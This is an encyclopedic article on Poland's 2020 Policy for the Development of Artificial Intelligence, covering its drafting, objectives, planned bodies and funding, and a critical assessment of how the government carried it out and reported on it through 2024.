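# Poland's 2020 Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Work to Replace It

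## How the 2020 policy came about and what it required of the government

The *Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland from 2020* (the 2020 policy) is a national strategy for AI. The Council of Ministers, Poland's cabinet, adopted it on 28 December 2020 under Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki. The government set 75 objectives in six areas, some due by 2023, some by 2027 and some later. An English translation is on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies that includes Poland.

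The policy is an annex to the cabinet's resolution no. 196. The government published both on 12 January 2021 in Monitor Polski, the official gazette for acts that bind only state bodies, and the resolution took effect the next day. On the day of publication, the government announced a move from promises to implementation on its AI portal on gov.pl.

### What the resolution could and could not do

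Under Article 93 of Poland's Constitution, a resolution of the Council of Ministers (the cabinet) is an internal act that binds only the bodies subordinate to the cabinet. The cabinet can use a resolution to give a minister a task, set a date for a report or tell ministries which aims to put first. It cannot use one to place duties on citizens or companies, or to amend a statute or allocate money from the state budget, which both require an act of parliament. Where an objective of the 2020 policy required new law or new powers for an institution, the Council of Ministers promised to amend the relevant acts separately.

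The resolution, published in the gazette as the Rada Ministrów's (Council of Ministers') *Polityka dla rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce od roku 2020* (2021), has four short paragraphs. The first establishes the policy, the second makes "the minister in charge of computerisation" responsible for carrying it out, the third contains the duty to report, and the fourth sets the date of entry into force. The quoted phrase is the standard legal term for whoever holds the digital portfolio. Prime Minister Morawiecki held it in December 2020, having taken it over in October when the government abolished the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The ministry returned only in 2023.

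The cabinet cited no statute as the basis for the resolution. This was lawful because Article 93 requires a statutory basis for the orders of individual ministers but not for cabinet resolutions. The draft that would repeal the resolution, the Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku* (2026), is based on the 2006 act on the principles of development policy.

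### From expert advice to a draft, 2018–2019

Deputy Prime Minister Jarosław Gowin spoke publicly about a national AI strategy in May 2018, at the Impact'18 congress. In *Expert*, a Science in Poland article that mentions his announcement, Dariusz Jemielniak of Kozminski University argued that Polish AI research could not develop much further without a clear strategic decision of this kind. France, Germany and the United Kingdom already had support programmes. All EU member states had signed a declaration of cooperation on AI in April 2018, and from June to November their officials met with the European Commission to write a Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Polish drafters later listed among the documents they had considered.

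The Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) began by inviting specialists from companies, universities, law firms and associations to work unpaid in four groups, on the data economy, funding, education, and ethics and law. Their recommendations make up most of the ministry's *Założenia do strategii AI w Polsce* ("Assumptions for an AI strategy in Poland"), dated 9 November 2018. Its legal annex is almost a hundred pages long. The contributors included people from IBM, Samsung, Google, Microsoft, the University of Warsaw and the Centrum Cyfrowe foundation.

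The data economy group divided its advice into horizons of two, six and twelve years, and the 2020 policy has a similar three-part timetable. For the six-year horizon, the group wanted the state to be a customer for data-driven projects and to fill shared data stores with public institutions' records. For the twelve-year horizon, it recommended little beyond constant monitoring because it considered opportunities and threats hard to foresee that far ahead.

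The recommendations did not commit the government to anything. In his preface, the minister, Marek Zagórski, presented them as a basis for a national debate and for a plan that the administration had yet to write. His ministry attached its own list of actions for 2018–2019, mostly worded in the conditional. The ministry would help to create a grant programme for AI in industry and administration, and would set up a hub for a network of AI centres at NASK, a state research institute. It would also launch a virtual institute to connect scattered research teams, and a "virtual chair" of AI law and ethics. Polish Science's *Polish researchers become leaders of the work on artificial intelligence* (2018), a short English notice, also mentions a proposal for a central repository of anonymous medical data that would be wholly or partly open.

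The work became a joint project on 26 February 2019, when the ministers of digital affairs, entrepreneurship and technology, science and higher education, and investment and development signed a memorandum setting up a drafting team. Its twelve members worked under Jan Filip Staniłko, head of the innovation department at the entrepreneurship ministry, and Robert Kroplewski, the digital minister's plenipotentiary for the information society. Kroplewski had led the digital ministry's AI team in 2018, and several of the drafters had advised the expert groups.

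Ciesielski, Flakiewicz and colleagues finished a consultation draft, *Polityka Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji w Polsce na lata 2019* (2019), on 20 August 2019. They based their case on economic sovereignty, arguing that unless Poland invested in its own AI, it would come to depend on foreign suppliers, and value created in Poland would flow to the countries and companies that controlled the systems best. They wanted Poland to join the 20 to 25% of countries that build AI, an aim they called ambitious but in line with the country's economic potential, and to have more than 700 AI-building firms by 2025.

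### The ministries' review in 2020

The Digital Affairs Committee, the inter-ministerial committee that reviews digital policy papers for the cabinet, considered the revised text by videoconference on 11 September 2020. Zagórski chaired the meeting and, as minister, also submitted the draft. The minutes, the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *nr 4/2020 z posiedzenia Komitetu Rady Ministrów do spraw Cyfryzacji* (2020), list comments from eight ministers and from the Government Legislation Centre, which vets legal drafts. Statistics Poland and the social insurance institution also commented, in an advisory capacity. The minutes record how the committee dealt with each set of comments but almost nothing of what the comments said, so they do not show which objections concerned the core of the policy.

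Most of the differences were settled by letter before the meeting. Of the finance ministry's eighteen comments, it accepted the Ministry of Digital Affairs' written position on six and withdrew the other twelve during the meeting. Its representative then confirmed that the text was ready to go to the next level. The Ministry of Funds and Regional Policy had sent sixteen comments after the deadline, and the committee left thirteen of them unexamined for a later working meeting. The committee accepted the draft with changes and recommended it to the Standing Committee of the Council of Ministers, the last stage before the full cabinet, on the understanding that the digital and funds ministries would deal with the remaining comments.

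Zagórski also spoke about the AI Policy Task Force, a team planned under the committee, and about having it coordinate a plan that would assign the policy's actions to particular bodies. Apparently, less than four months before the policy was adopted, no body was yet responsible for some of those actions.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The 2019 draft covered 2019 to 2027 and was organized around nine conditions for a Polish AI "ecosystem", including data, skills, funding, infrastructure and technical standards. The final text has no end date. Its main chapters cover the six areas, each with short-, medium- and long-term objectives, and much of the ecosystem material moved to an appendix. The planned brand for Polish AI changed from "+PL" to "Invented in Poland".

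A more important change put a single minister in charge of the policy instead of the Digital Affairs Committee. Ciesielski and colleagues had given the Committee the whole strategy, along with a new status as the body responsible for the state's digital transformation at home and abroad. It would have evaluated progress periodically, proposed updates and called for legislation. In the adopted version, the minister carries out the policy and the Task Force does the operational work. The decision to give the Committee wider powers was left to the prime minister, who could do so later by ordinance. A single minister is easier to hold to account than a committee, but has no obvious way to make other ministers act when they fall behind, unless that minister is also the prime minister, as Morawiecki was when the policy was adopted.

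The cabinet also reassigned smaller tasks. Under the 2019 draft, the labour minister would have created an observatory of AI's effects on the labour market. The final text gave that job to the digital minister, in cooperation with the labour minister. For ethics and law, the draft proposed the virtual chair, an independent advisory body formed with universities that would publish its analyses. The final text's list of coordinating bodies instead includes a legislative team appointed by the minister. The list also omits a cybersecurity centre for AI at NASK, which under the draft could have intervened to prevent or contain attacks.

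### The planned machinery

The cabinet required each responsible minister to send the minister in charge of computerisation a yearly implementation plan listing actions, objectives, planned costs and sources of funding. The plan had to cover both the ministry and the institutions the minister supervised. Ministers also had to state how they would make their grants, subsidies and public procurement reward recipients and contractors for using AI.

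The AI Policy Task Force would then review the plans. It was also to monitor and coordinate the work of public institutions, recommend priority projects and schedules, and propose changes to the objectives as the technology developed. The Digital Affairs Committee was to appoint the task force at the digital minister's request. The task force's chair was to be the prime minister's plenipotentiary for GovTech, a government programme for bringing new technology into public administration. According to AmCham's *The Government Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland* (2021), Justyna Orłowska held that office in February 2021, when the American Chamber of Commerce invited her to present the policy to its members. Morawiecki was both prime minister and digital minister, so he answered for the policy to a cabinet he chaired, and his own plenipotentiary was to lead the team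 that reviewed the plans.

At the end of the cycle, the Task Force would draft a report on the year's work and send it to the Digital Affairs Committee. After the Committee had considered it, the minister would present it to the Council of Ministers. The resolution required the minister to do this by 1 September each year, starting in 2021, for the previous year. Read literally, this rule meant that the first report would cover 2020, when the policy existed for only four days and was not yet in force. The first report on a full year was due in September 2022. The resolution set no date for the ministers' plans, on which the rest of the cycle depended, and no consequence for a late or missing report.

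Five more bodies were to support the Task Force, all of them appointed by the minister in charge of computerisation.

| Planned body | Task |
|---|---|
| AI Contact Point | Support and coordinate those involved in EU funding programmes such as Digital Europe and Horizon Europe; based at the centre that runs the Digital Poland programme |
| AI Observatory for the Labour Market | Monitor and study the effect of AI on employment, with the labour minister |
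| Observatory for International AI and Digital Transformation Policy | Follow other countries' AI policies and rules and global trends, and recommend international initiatives, with the foreign ministry |
| AI Council | Help to identify research challenges and flagship projects, define standards for the use of AI in Poland, and coordinate public aid programmes |
| AI Legislative Team | Deal with the legal and ethical questions that arise in carrying out the policy |

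The AI Council was to meet as needed and bring together academia, business, non-governmental organisations and the administration. It had the broadest responsibilities of the five bodies, including a role in allocating state budget funds and advising on local government budgets. But the Council of Ministers left it to the Task Force to propose the members, working methods, powers and funding of all these bodies. When the policy was adopted, they had little more than names and purposes, and nobody could settle the details until the Task Force existed.

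### Scope and definition

The policy does not cover the state's activities in national security and defence, though the cabinet expected civilian and military institutions to cooperate wherever this served the priorities of the National Security Strategy of May 2020. The corresponding introductory note in the 2019 draft contained no such exclusion, and that draft included digital battlefield management among the benefits of AI.

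The cabinet adopted the OECD expert group's definition of "AI system", which the 2019 draft had used together with one from the European Commission's expert group. Under the OECD definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that can influence its environment by making recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. It uses data from people or machines to perceive a real or virtual environment, condenses those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to work out possible courses of action. Its three parts are sensors that collect data, an operational logic that turns the data into an output, and actuators that act on that output. In a smart electricity grid, for example, the sensors would be meters, the operational logic would be a program that forecasts demand, and the actuators would be switches that redirect power.

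The definition is broad enough to cover both older rule-based programs and software that learns from data, because it allows the model to be built by hand or automatically by a computer. This breadth did little harm in a policy meant to support AI, since no company's legal duties depended on whether its product counted as AI. Polish law had no definition of AI at the time, and the cabinet listed one among the legal questions still to be settled, alongside its opposition to legal personality for AI systems.

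## What the 2020 policy set out to achieve, and how it would be measured and paid for

The 2020 policy's general aim was to help society, companies, researchers and public administration benefit from AI while protecting human dignity and fair competition. The Council of Ministers named nine priority sectors, including healthcare, energy, agriculture and public administration, and estimated the benefit of using AI in them at about 2.65% of GDP. It cited the 2018 expert group on funding and gave no year by which the benefit would appear.

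The policy sets 75 objectives under this general aim. Each is a result to reach, such as higher demand for AI products. Most of the objectives due by 2023 or 2027 come with a list of tools, meaning actions that should produce the result. The 24 long-term objectives have no tools and describe Poland at some time after 2027 in the present tense, as if the work were already done.

| Area | Short-term (by 2023) | Medium-term (by 2027) | Long-term (after 2027) | Total |
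|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Innovative companies | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Science | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Education | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| International cooperation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Public sector | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 21 | 24 | 75 |

These numbers follow the official gazette. The illustrated Polish edition on gov.pl mistakenly shows a short-term objective for international cooperation as a tool of the objective before it, so counting from that edition gives 74. The policy also classifies objectives and tools inconsistently in places. It lists using AI to monitor and improve the natural environment as a tool in the chapter on companies and, in the same words, as an objective in the chapter on the public sector.

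### The six areas

The cabinet's goals for society mainly concerned work. It cited estimates that existing technology could automate 49% of working time in Poland by 2030, and that 130 new jobs would appear for every 100 old ones. By 2023 the government was to identify occupations that might soon disappear and prepare retraining for their workers. Other short-term objectives dealt with the ethics of AI, public trust and the recruitment of specialists from abroad. The tools included model farms where agricultural advisers would show farmers what AI could do. By 2027 the state would remove legal obstacles for new AI companies and regulate intellectual property in works made with AI. In the long term, Poland would be among the ten countries best prepared to use AI, and people subject to AI systems would know their rights and be protected from the systems' errors.

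Poland has few large private companies and, according to the cabinet, the most extensive state ownership of business in the OECD. The plan for companies therefore relied heavily on the state as a buyer. The government would write AI requirements into the specifications of publicly funded investments, such as the Via Carpathia road and the programme to restore bus services. The Ministry of State Assets would help identify state-controlled companies with potential in AI, which would then include AI in their business strategies. To increase supply, the cabinet planned publicly guaranteed loans and zones for testing autonomous vehicles on stretches of road, on public waters and in parts of cities. It also planned higher spending on AI in defence and security, although the policy formally excludes the state's activities in that field. The long-term objectives include at least one internationally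 recognised AI company based in Poland and a place among the top 25% of economies that produce innovative AI.

The cabinet acknowledged that every Polish university was far from the top of the international research rankings, and that the country's universities and companies were far behind those of developed countries in AI. Its two short-term objectives for science were to teach practical AI across university courses, including the humanities and arts, and to support research on Polish problems, such as machine processing of the Polish language. For the language work, it planned to offer grants, remove legal barriers to mining copyrighted Polish texts, and give preference to projects that release their trained models and data. By 2027 it wanted more "implementation doctorates", in which a doctoral student solves a practical problem for an employer. Its long-term aim was for Polish researchers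 to publish more AI papers and obtain more AI patents than the OECD average.

For schools, the Council of Ministers planned lessons about AI from the first years of primary education, scholarships for gifted pupils, and small grants for openly licensed teaching materials. By 2023, selected schools would try out the programming language Python, while primary and secondary schools generally would receive machine-learning packages such as PyTorch and scikit-learn, which programmers normally use through Python. By 2027, Poland would organise or co-organise an international AI olympiad. In the long term, it aimed to lead Europe in teaching AI at upper secondary level.

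Under international cooperation, the policy aimed to attract investment with tax relief for companies that build research centres in Poland and with a digital innovation hub specialising in trustworthy AI. By 2027, Poland was also to establish permanent cooperation on AI with eleven countries and join Digital Nations, a group of governments with advanced digital services. The long-term objectives in this area include having a long-term AI strategy. The eleven countries include North Korea, almost certainly a mistake for South Korea. The mistake is not confined to the English translation, since the Council of Ministers also printed "Koreą Północną" (North Korea) in the official gazette.

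The policy sets nine short-term objectives for the public sector, more than for any other area. The cabinet wanted to open more public data, use AI to forecast threats in crises, and make medical data available for research, anonymised or pseudonymised unless the person concerned expressly agreed otherwise. Officials would learn to use procurement procedures other than the ordinary tender so that the public sector would order more AI. The ninth objective was to promote Poland through its role as host of the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2020, but the cabinet adopted the policy with three days of that year left. In the long term, citizens, researchers and industry would be able to use public data easily and in machine-readable form, with guarantees for the people whose data it was.

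### Rules for algorithms in public administration

The second short-term objective for the public sector, with two tools for achieving it, was to develop rules on transparency, auditing and accountability for the algorithms that public administration uses.

The first was a compulsory self-assessment before a system goes into use. An office would have to state what problem the system should solve, who is responsible for how it works, what errors it might make, including bias, and what the office would do about them. Suppose a ministry wanted a program to rank grant applications by their chance of success. Its officials might write that applications take too long to process, that a named department is responsible for the rankings, and that the supplier is responsible for the software. They would note that a program trained on past awards could favour regions that had won before, and that staff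 would reread a sample of the low-ranked applications to check for this.

The second tool applied after a decision was made. The government would develop a model explanation of decisions made with the help of AI, and a way to appeal against them, particularly where they directly affected civil rights and freedoms. Article 78 of Poland's Constitution already gives people the right to appeal against first-instance decisions, with exceptions set by statute. The explanation was therefore probably the bigger change, since a rejected applicant can hardly contest a ranking without knowing what produced it.

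In other areas of the plan, the cabinet (Rada Ministrów) wanted pilot projects with risk assessments and model explanations, partly to inspire similar standards in the EU, and methods for independent audits of AI systems. The audits would have added an outside check, which both of the objective's own tools lack. The cabinet did not decide who would read the self-assessments, whether the public could see them, or what would happen if an office skipped one. A general duty would have required a statute, because a cabinet resolution does not bind local governments. An enforceable right to an explanation would also have required a statute.

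The cabinet took a position on liability but did not make it an objective. A single line in the appendix makes producers of AI liable for damage on the basis of diligence and operators on the basis of risk. A producer would pay only if it had failed to take due care, while an operator would pay even without fault. This was milder for producers than the EU's general rule on defective products, which makes them liable without fault, though lawyers disagreed about whether software alone counted as a product. The cabinet also wanted to distinguish operators from end users, and expected the test zones for autonomous vehicles to help define the limits of each party's liability.

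The same appendix opposes giving AI legal personality. Elsewhere the cabinet assigned responsibility for AI to people and their organisations, which can have legal capacity. If an AI system had legal personality, it could itself be a defendant, and a company might try to shift its liability onto a system that owns nothing.

### How progress would be measured

The cabinet gave the short- and medium-term objectives no indicators, which are measurable quantities that show whether the government has reached an objective. It left the choice of indicators to the AI Policy Task Force, which did not yet exist. The long-term objectives contain the nearest things to indicators.

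| Long-term target | What one could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten of the AI Readiness Index | Poland's published rank | Starting rank |
| Top 25% of economies producing innovative AI | Nothing as written | A ranking, a list of economies, a definition of "producing" |
| At least one internationally recognised AI company based in Poland | Where a company has its head office | A test of recognition |
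| AI publications above the OECD average | Papers at named conferences | Starting number, full list of journals, method of averaging |
| AI patents above the OECD average | Patent office records | Starting number, choice of patent office, definition of an AI patent |
| Pupils at the very top in Europe in studies such as PISA | Published test scores | The rank that counts as the very top |

No target in the table has a year or a responsible body. Each of the six areas has a list of "strategic partners", from nine in education to 21 in three other areas, but the lists do not assign partners to individual objectives. The social insurance institution and the Ministry of National Defence are on all six lists.

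The AI Readiness Index is the clearest of the targets because an outside consultancy, Oxford Insights, calculates it. But the index measures how prepared governments are to use AI, which is only part of what the cabinet meant by a country ready for AI. Oxford Insights can also change its method, so Poland's ranking could rise or fall without any change in the country.

The publications target could have been a good indicator. The cabinet named three suitable conferences and, when it described how far Poland was behind, cited a 2019 ranking of countries based on papers at two leading AI conferences. But it did not give Poland's place in that ranking or use that place as a baseline. It also did not say whether to compare total publications or publications per inhabitant. This matters because small countries with strong AI research, such as Switzerland and Israel, would raise an average of national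 per-inhabitant rates far more than an average of totals.

The target for pupils is based on PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. For this target the Rada Ministrów did give a baseline of 516 points in mathematics in 2018, 27 above the OECD average. Only two European countries, Estonia and the Netherlands, scored higher. Poland was arguably already at the top on that measure, so the government only had to keep it there.

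Other long-term objectives are even weaker. One is that Polish scientists should often be nominated for prizes such as computer science's Turing Award, whose nominations are confidential. Another is a "significant" level of venture capital investment, but the policy gives no amount. A third concerns technology companies listed both in Warsaw and on one of the world's largest stock indices, though companies are listed on exchanges, and an index only measures share prices. In the illustrated edition, the last public-sector objective is that Poles should be among the authors most cited in publications "concerning", where the sentence breaks off. The 2019 draft set a target of more than 700 AI-building firms by 2025, but the final text calls only for an increase in the number of firms.

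Some of the tools are easier to check than the objectives they serve. By 2027, all data open under the law on public information should be directly available as a file or through a programming interface, which an auditor could test on a sample. It is also easy to check whether Poland has joined Digital Nations.

### The money

The resolution has no clause on funding, and the cabinet did not estimate the cost of any objective. It included a table of 20 public programmes that support innovation, noting that AI projects could also apply to them. The programmes' budgets total PLN 9.18 billion.

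| Programme | Purpose | PLN million |
|---|---|---|
| New Energy | Energy technology for companies and local governments | 2,500 |
| Polish Development Fund's venture capital funds | Investment in technology companies | about 2,500 |
| Fast Track | Industrial research and development | 1,200 |
| INFOSTRATEG | Research on selected machine-learning problems | 840 |
| European Digital Innovation Hubs | Help for companies and offices with digital technology | 470 |
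| BRIdge Alfa | Very early-stage technology ventures | 400 |
| Start-ups in Eastern Poland | Growth of young companies | 300 |
| AI Tech | University education in AI and cybersecurity | 81 |
| Implementation doctorates in AI | Doctoral research with companies | 47 |
| Eleven smaller programmes | Mostly start-ups, applied research and public contests | 842 |

Only INFOSTRATEG, AI Tech and the implementation doctorates are specifically for AI. Together they come to PLN 968 million, about a tenth of the total and roughly €210 million at the exchange rate of late 2020. By comparison, France had set aside €1.5 billion for its AI strategy, according to the cabinet. More than half of the Polish total comes from New Energy and the venture capital funds, and a company could draw on either without using AI.

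The total is also unreliable because it may count one fund twice and it adds up budgets for different periods. The fund, PFR NCBR CVC, appears under the National Centre for Research and Development, in an entry worth PLN 110 million, and again among the Polish Development Fund's venture capital funds. If the second figure includes the first, the total falls to PLN 9.07 billion. In notes to the gazette version, the cabinet explained that one budget is for a single year, another is for 2019–2020, and the one for the European hubs is a forecast for 2021–2027 that includes EU money. It also noted that PLN 600 million of the New Energy budget was for a programme still in preparation. The illustrated edition has the same table without these notes, so the figures look comparable. AI Tech had only applied for its funding when the cabinet adopted the policy.

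The cabinet hoped to improve on this in two ways. The funding institutions and the Task Force would regularly review whether enough of the money in existing programmes went to AI, and could redesign some of the programmes. Poland would also ask the EU for separate AI instruments in its 2021–2027 budget, with the money divided in proportion to the size of each member state's economy. The ministers' yearly implementation plans were to contain the first cost figures for the objectives.

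## How the 2020 policy was carried out

The government apparently missed the first three deadlines for its yearly reports on the policy. In June 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs prepared a single report covering 2020–2023. The ministry counted 65 of the 75 objectives as achieved, but concluded in the same presentation that it could not tell whether, or how far, the government had carried out the policy.

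### Advisers and coordinators

The government began by recruiting advisers. On 1 March 2021, seven weeks after publishing the policy, it used its gov.pl AI portal to invite applications for an AI Working Group, with a deadline of 15 March. This group was not one of the six bodies planned in the policy. By 2022 it had 350 experts in 14 thematic subgroups, according to a state secretary at the Ministry of Digital Affairs in a reply to written questions from the MP Paulina Matysiak (Standerski, 2024).

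The experts mostly wrote reports. Interreg Europe, an EU programme for cooperation between regions, lists on its website their work on AI in transport and finance, on how the EU's planned AI rules would fit with other law, and on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. These publications did not commit the government. *Uczenie ustawiczne w zakresie sztucznej inteligencji* (Jankowski, Kaczurba and colleagues, 2023), a report on lifelong learning, states that its views do not necessarily reflect the government's position.

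From 2022, a Task Force for Breakthrough Technologies coordinated this group and others on the internet of things, blockchain, quantum communication and high-performance computing. The digital minister could do little alone, as the internet of things group's work showed. Its members wrote a report on the legal changes that companies wanted, and the digital ministry forwarded proposals outside its remit to other ministries, including infrastructure, agriculture, climate and health. In January 2024 those ministries had yet to analyse them or respond. The group also wanted a law on liability for errors by connected devices in dealings between businesses or between businesses and public bodies. The justice ministry had refused to start work on one, and Standerski could report only that the matter was on hold in case the ministry changed its mind.

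In the second half of 2023, the ministry merged the AI and internet of things groups. It replaced the subgroups with a programme council and a common pool of experts, who could volunteer for short projects. On 31 October, two months before the first deadline for the science objectives, the ministry asked in a letter for help in compiling a catalogue of Polish AI research teams (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Katalog polskich zespołów badawczych AI*, 2023).

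There is much less evidence of coordination. Standerski described the working groups at length in January 2024 without mentioning the AI Policy Task Force. This omission is weak evidence that the task force did not yet exist, because Matysiak had asked only about the breakthrough technologies team. But five months later, the ministry's review listed a team with real capacity to coordinate as something still to be built. The task force was active at some point in 2024, since it later submitted a report for that year.

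Standerski does not mention any of the five supporting bodies either. The AI Working Group did some of the work the cabinet had intended for the AI Council and the AI Legislative Team, such as analysing new regulation, but it had no say in how public money was spent. According to Poland Weekly's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Team for Poland* (2024), the new government's Digital Affairs Minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, then appointed another advisory team, PL/AI, to recommend ways of using AI in particular areas of the state's work.

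Responsibility for monitoring later moved further down the hierarchy. In Komitet do spraw Cyfryzacji's *Decyzja nr 6/2025 Przewodniczącego Komitetu do spraw Cyfryzacji* (2026), signed in June 2026 despite the 2025 in its number, Standerski set up a breakthrough technologies task force and made it responsible for monitoring how the government carries out its AI policies. The task force continues the unfinished work of a team established in May 2024. Its head is a director or deputy director of a department in the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and its members receive no pay. In 2020, the cabinet had wanted the monitoring to be led by the prime minister's plenipotentiary for GovTech, who would have had far more influence over other ministries than a department director.

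### The review of 2020–2023

The main account of the review is *Projekt informacji o realizacji działań w ramach Polityki AI za lata 2020-2023*, a short presentation to the Digital Affairs Committee by the ministry's research and innovation department (Departament Badań i Innowacji). The presentation covers four years, but its title uses the resolution's term for the yearly report. This suggests that the ministry had not already submitted all the reports due in September 2021, 2022 and 2023.

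Public offices told the ministry what they had done and decided for themselves which of their activities came under the policy. The ministries then had about a week to agree on the text. The committee's secretary wrote to them on 21 June 2024, and the culture ministry sent comments on 26 June. The Ministry of Digital Affairs accepted these comments on 28 June, and Wyrobiec (2024), a deputy culture minister, confirmed his ministry's agreement the same day.

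The department counted all 16 objectives for society as achieved. In the other five areas, it had no information on ten objectives.

| Area | Objective without information | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More state-controlled companies with AI projects | 2023 or 2027 |
| Companies | More firms supplying AI, including firms listed in Warsaw | 2023 or 2027 |
| Science | More AI patents than the OECD average | After 2027 |
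| Education | European lead in teaching AI at upper secondary level | After 2027 |
| Education | Pupils at the very top in Europe in studies such as PISA | After 2027 |
| Education | Co-organising European and world contests in mathematics and AI | After 2027 |
| International cooperation | AI testing and excellence centres that work with foreign partners | After 2027 |
| Public sector | Rules for obtaining data from public and municipal companies through programming interfaces | 2023 or 2027 |
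| Public sector | More public orders for AI, using GovTech's tools | 2023 or 2027 |
| Public sector | Guarantees for citizens whose data researchers or industry use | After 2027 |

The department had information on 65 objectives and counted all of them as achieved. It classified no objective as failed, late or partly achieved. In practice, "achieved" seems to have meant that at least one office had reported a relevant activity.

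The deadlines alone make the figure hard to accept. Six of the ten gaps concern long-term objectives, so the department counted 18 of the 24 goals for the period after 2027 as achieved by the end of 2023. Since only four gaps remain, it must also have counted at least 17 of the 21 medium-term objectives, which were due by 2027. By its count, at least 35 of the 65 achieved objectives were therefore met years early, although the government had not yet produced a yearly report on the policy.

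Some of the results are also wrong or impossible to verify. One society objective counted as achieved was a place in the top ten of the AI Readiness Index, but Oxford Insights did not rank Poland in the top ten in any edition from 2020 to 2023. In its *Uzasadnienie* (2026), the official justification for replacing the policy, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji hoped for a place in the top 10–20 of the same index by 2030, slightly lower than the position it had counted as achieved two years earlier. The 65 also include two targets that nobody could check: frequent nominations for prizes such as the Turing Award, and a place in the top quarter of economies producing innovative AI.

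Work had barely begun on the model farms, one of the tools for the society objectives. Standerski told parliament that a 15-month EU-funded project to determine how such demonstration farms should develop had formally started on 11 December 2023.

The ten gaps don't reliably show which objectives failed either. The only long-term target with a baseline used PISA scores, and the OECD had published new results in December 2023. Polish pupils scored 489 points in mathematics, 27 fewer than in 2018. The department could have reported that Poland had moved away from the target, but it listed the objective as lacking information. Another gap concerned citizens whose data others use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had given them enforceable rights since 2018, whatever the offices reported.

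The four gaps with earlier deadlines matter more. Three of them concern companies that the state or local governments own, or orders that public bodies and those companies place. After three years, the ministry could not tell whether the state was buying more AI, although the cabinet's plan for companies depended on the state buying more.

### Why the ministry could not judge the result

The Departament Badań i Innowacji acknowledged these limits. It asked the committee to treat its material as a collection of activities that offices themselves considered part of the policy. It also named four things the government had to improve: responsibility for tasks, the capacity to coordinate them, staff and money, and ways to measure progress.

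The department wanted each task clearly assigned to a particular body. According to the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, Marek Zagórski mentioned a plan for this in September 2020, but the cabinet adopted the policy without it. The ministers' yearly implementation plans could have filled the gap and let the department compare what ministries had promised with what they had done. The department apparently had no usable set of these plans, since it said it could analyse the contributions of individual offices only to a limited extent.

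The second fault was that no team was able to coordinate the policy and carry it out, although this was the task force's job. The exchange with the justice ministry over connected devices suggests that such a team would also have needed support from the prime minister or the cabinet, since expertise was not lacking. That support was available in principle while Mateusz Morawiecki was both prime minister and digital minister.

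The department also found that nobody had assigned the people and money needed to carry out the policy. This problem continued after the review, and in 2026 the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji noted that many institutions were still distributing money for AI projects at the same time. The fourth fault, measurement, arose because the policy lacked indicators. Several years later, even a well-run task force would have struggled to reconstruct starting values for 2020.

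### What the policy added

Much of what the government reported under the policy had begun earlier or had another cause. When the cabinet adopted the policy, its list of existing funding already included INFOSTRATEG, the largest programme specifically for AI. The programme may well have produced good research, but the department's presentation contains no figures for its spending, projects or results. The science targets the programme might have influenced most directly were those for publications and patents. The department counted the first as achieved and had no information on the second.

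The application to fund the AI Tech academy also predated the policy. Standerski reported in January 2024 that the academy had developed and tested a model for training specialists in AI, machine learning and cybersecurity. He did not say how many people had graduated, so it is unclear how much the academy reduced the shortage of specialists. In 2026, the ministry still listed that shortage among the country's main problems.

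GovTech is the clearest test of whether the policy changed the state's own behaviour. The department had no information on whether public bodies had used the programme's tools to order more AI. Public bodies have to publish notices for their larger contracts, so the ministry could have made a rough count of those involving AI. Without such a count for 2020 or 2023, there is no basis for crediting the policy with an increase in AI orders.

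The objective of setting rules for algorithms in public administration is more troubling, because the department counted it as achieved. When Matysiak asked about ethical standards, Standerski cited the policy's principles, Poland's acceptance of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and Poland's support for EU bans on manipulative systems and social scoring. He did not mention the planned self-assessment or the model explanation and appeal procedure. In 2026 the ministry still wrote of the need to introduce transparent rules and oversight mechanisms.

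Binding rules came instead from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems that applies in all member states. It requires public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and it gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. These duties resemble the two Polish tools, but the EU would have adopted them without the 2020 policy, and they do not cover every algorithm that a Polish office might use.

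A related objective was for Poland to be among the most active countries in the ethical use of data. The English edition of the Polish government's *Policy for Artificial Intelligence Development in Poland from 2020* (2020) lists four tools for this objective, three of which are participation in initiatives of UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe. Poland already belonged to all three organisations, so even an accurate report of continued participation would show very little about the policy's effect.

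The education ministry told Standerski that pupils learned the basics of AI through computer science curricula introduced in 2017 and 2019, before the cabinet adopted the policy. It also planned to equip at least 12,000 primary and 4,000 secondary schools with AI laboratories under Poland's EU-backed recovery plan, and to train at least 11,000 teachers at a cost of about PLN 11 million. These were still plans in January 2024. The completed work consisted of two guides on AI for teachers and a pilot course of 90-minute webinars for secondary school pupils and teachers.

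The policy more plausibly contributed to the work on Polish language models. By January 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs was supporting PLLuM, a project to build an open large language model for Polish, and in 2026 the ministry wanted public offices to test the model in drafting documents and managing information. PLLuM closely fits the 2020 plan to favour language projects that release their models. But ChatGPT's success had already given many governments a reason to support models in their own languages, and Standerski cited generative AI as a reason to update the policy. The 2020 policy probably made PLLuM easier to justify, without being its main cause.

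The policy's influence is easiest to see in the AI Working Group. The ministry recruited the group within weeks of publishing the policy, and its experts referred to the policy's objectives in their work. Even so, the group built on the ministry's expert groups of 2018. The policy gave the experts a common programme and a reason to keep meeting, but no incentive for ministers to act on their advice.

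### The task force's report for 2024

Two teams reported to the Digital Affairs Committee on their 2024 work. The committee accepted the breakthrough technologies team's report in July 2025, and its secretary, Bis-Płaza (2025), informed the ministries. The AI Policy Task Force's report followed in September. A new law gave the committee a statutory basis between the two reports, but the committee handled both by correspondence, without a meeting.

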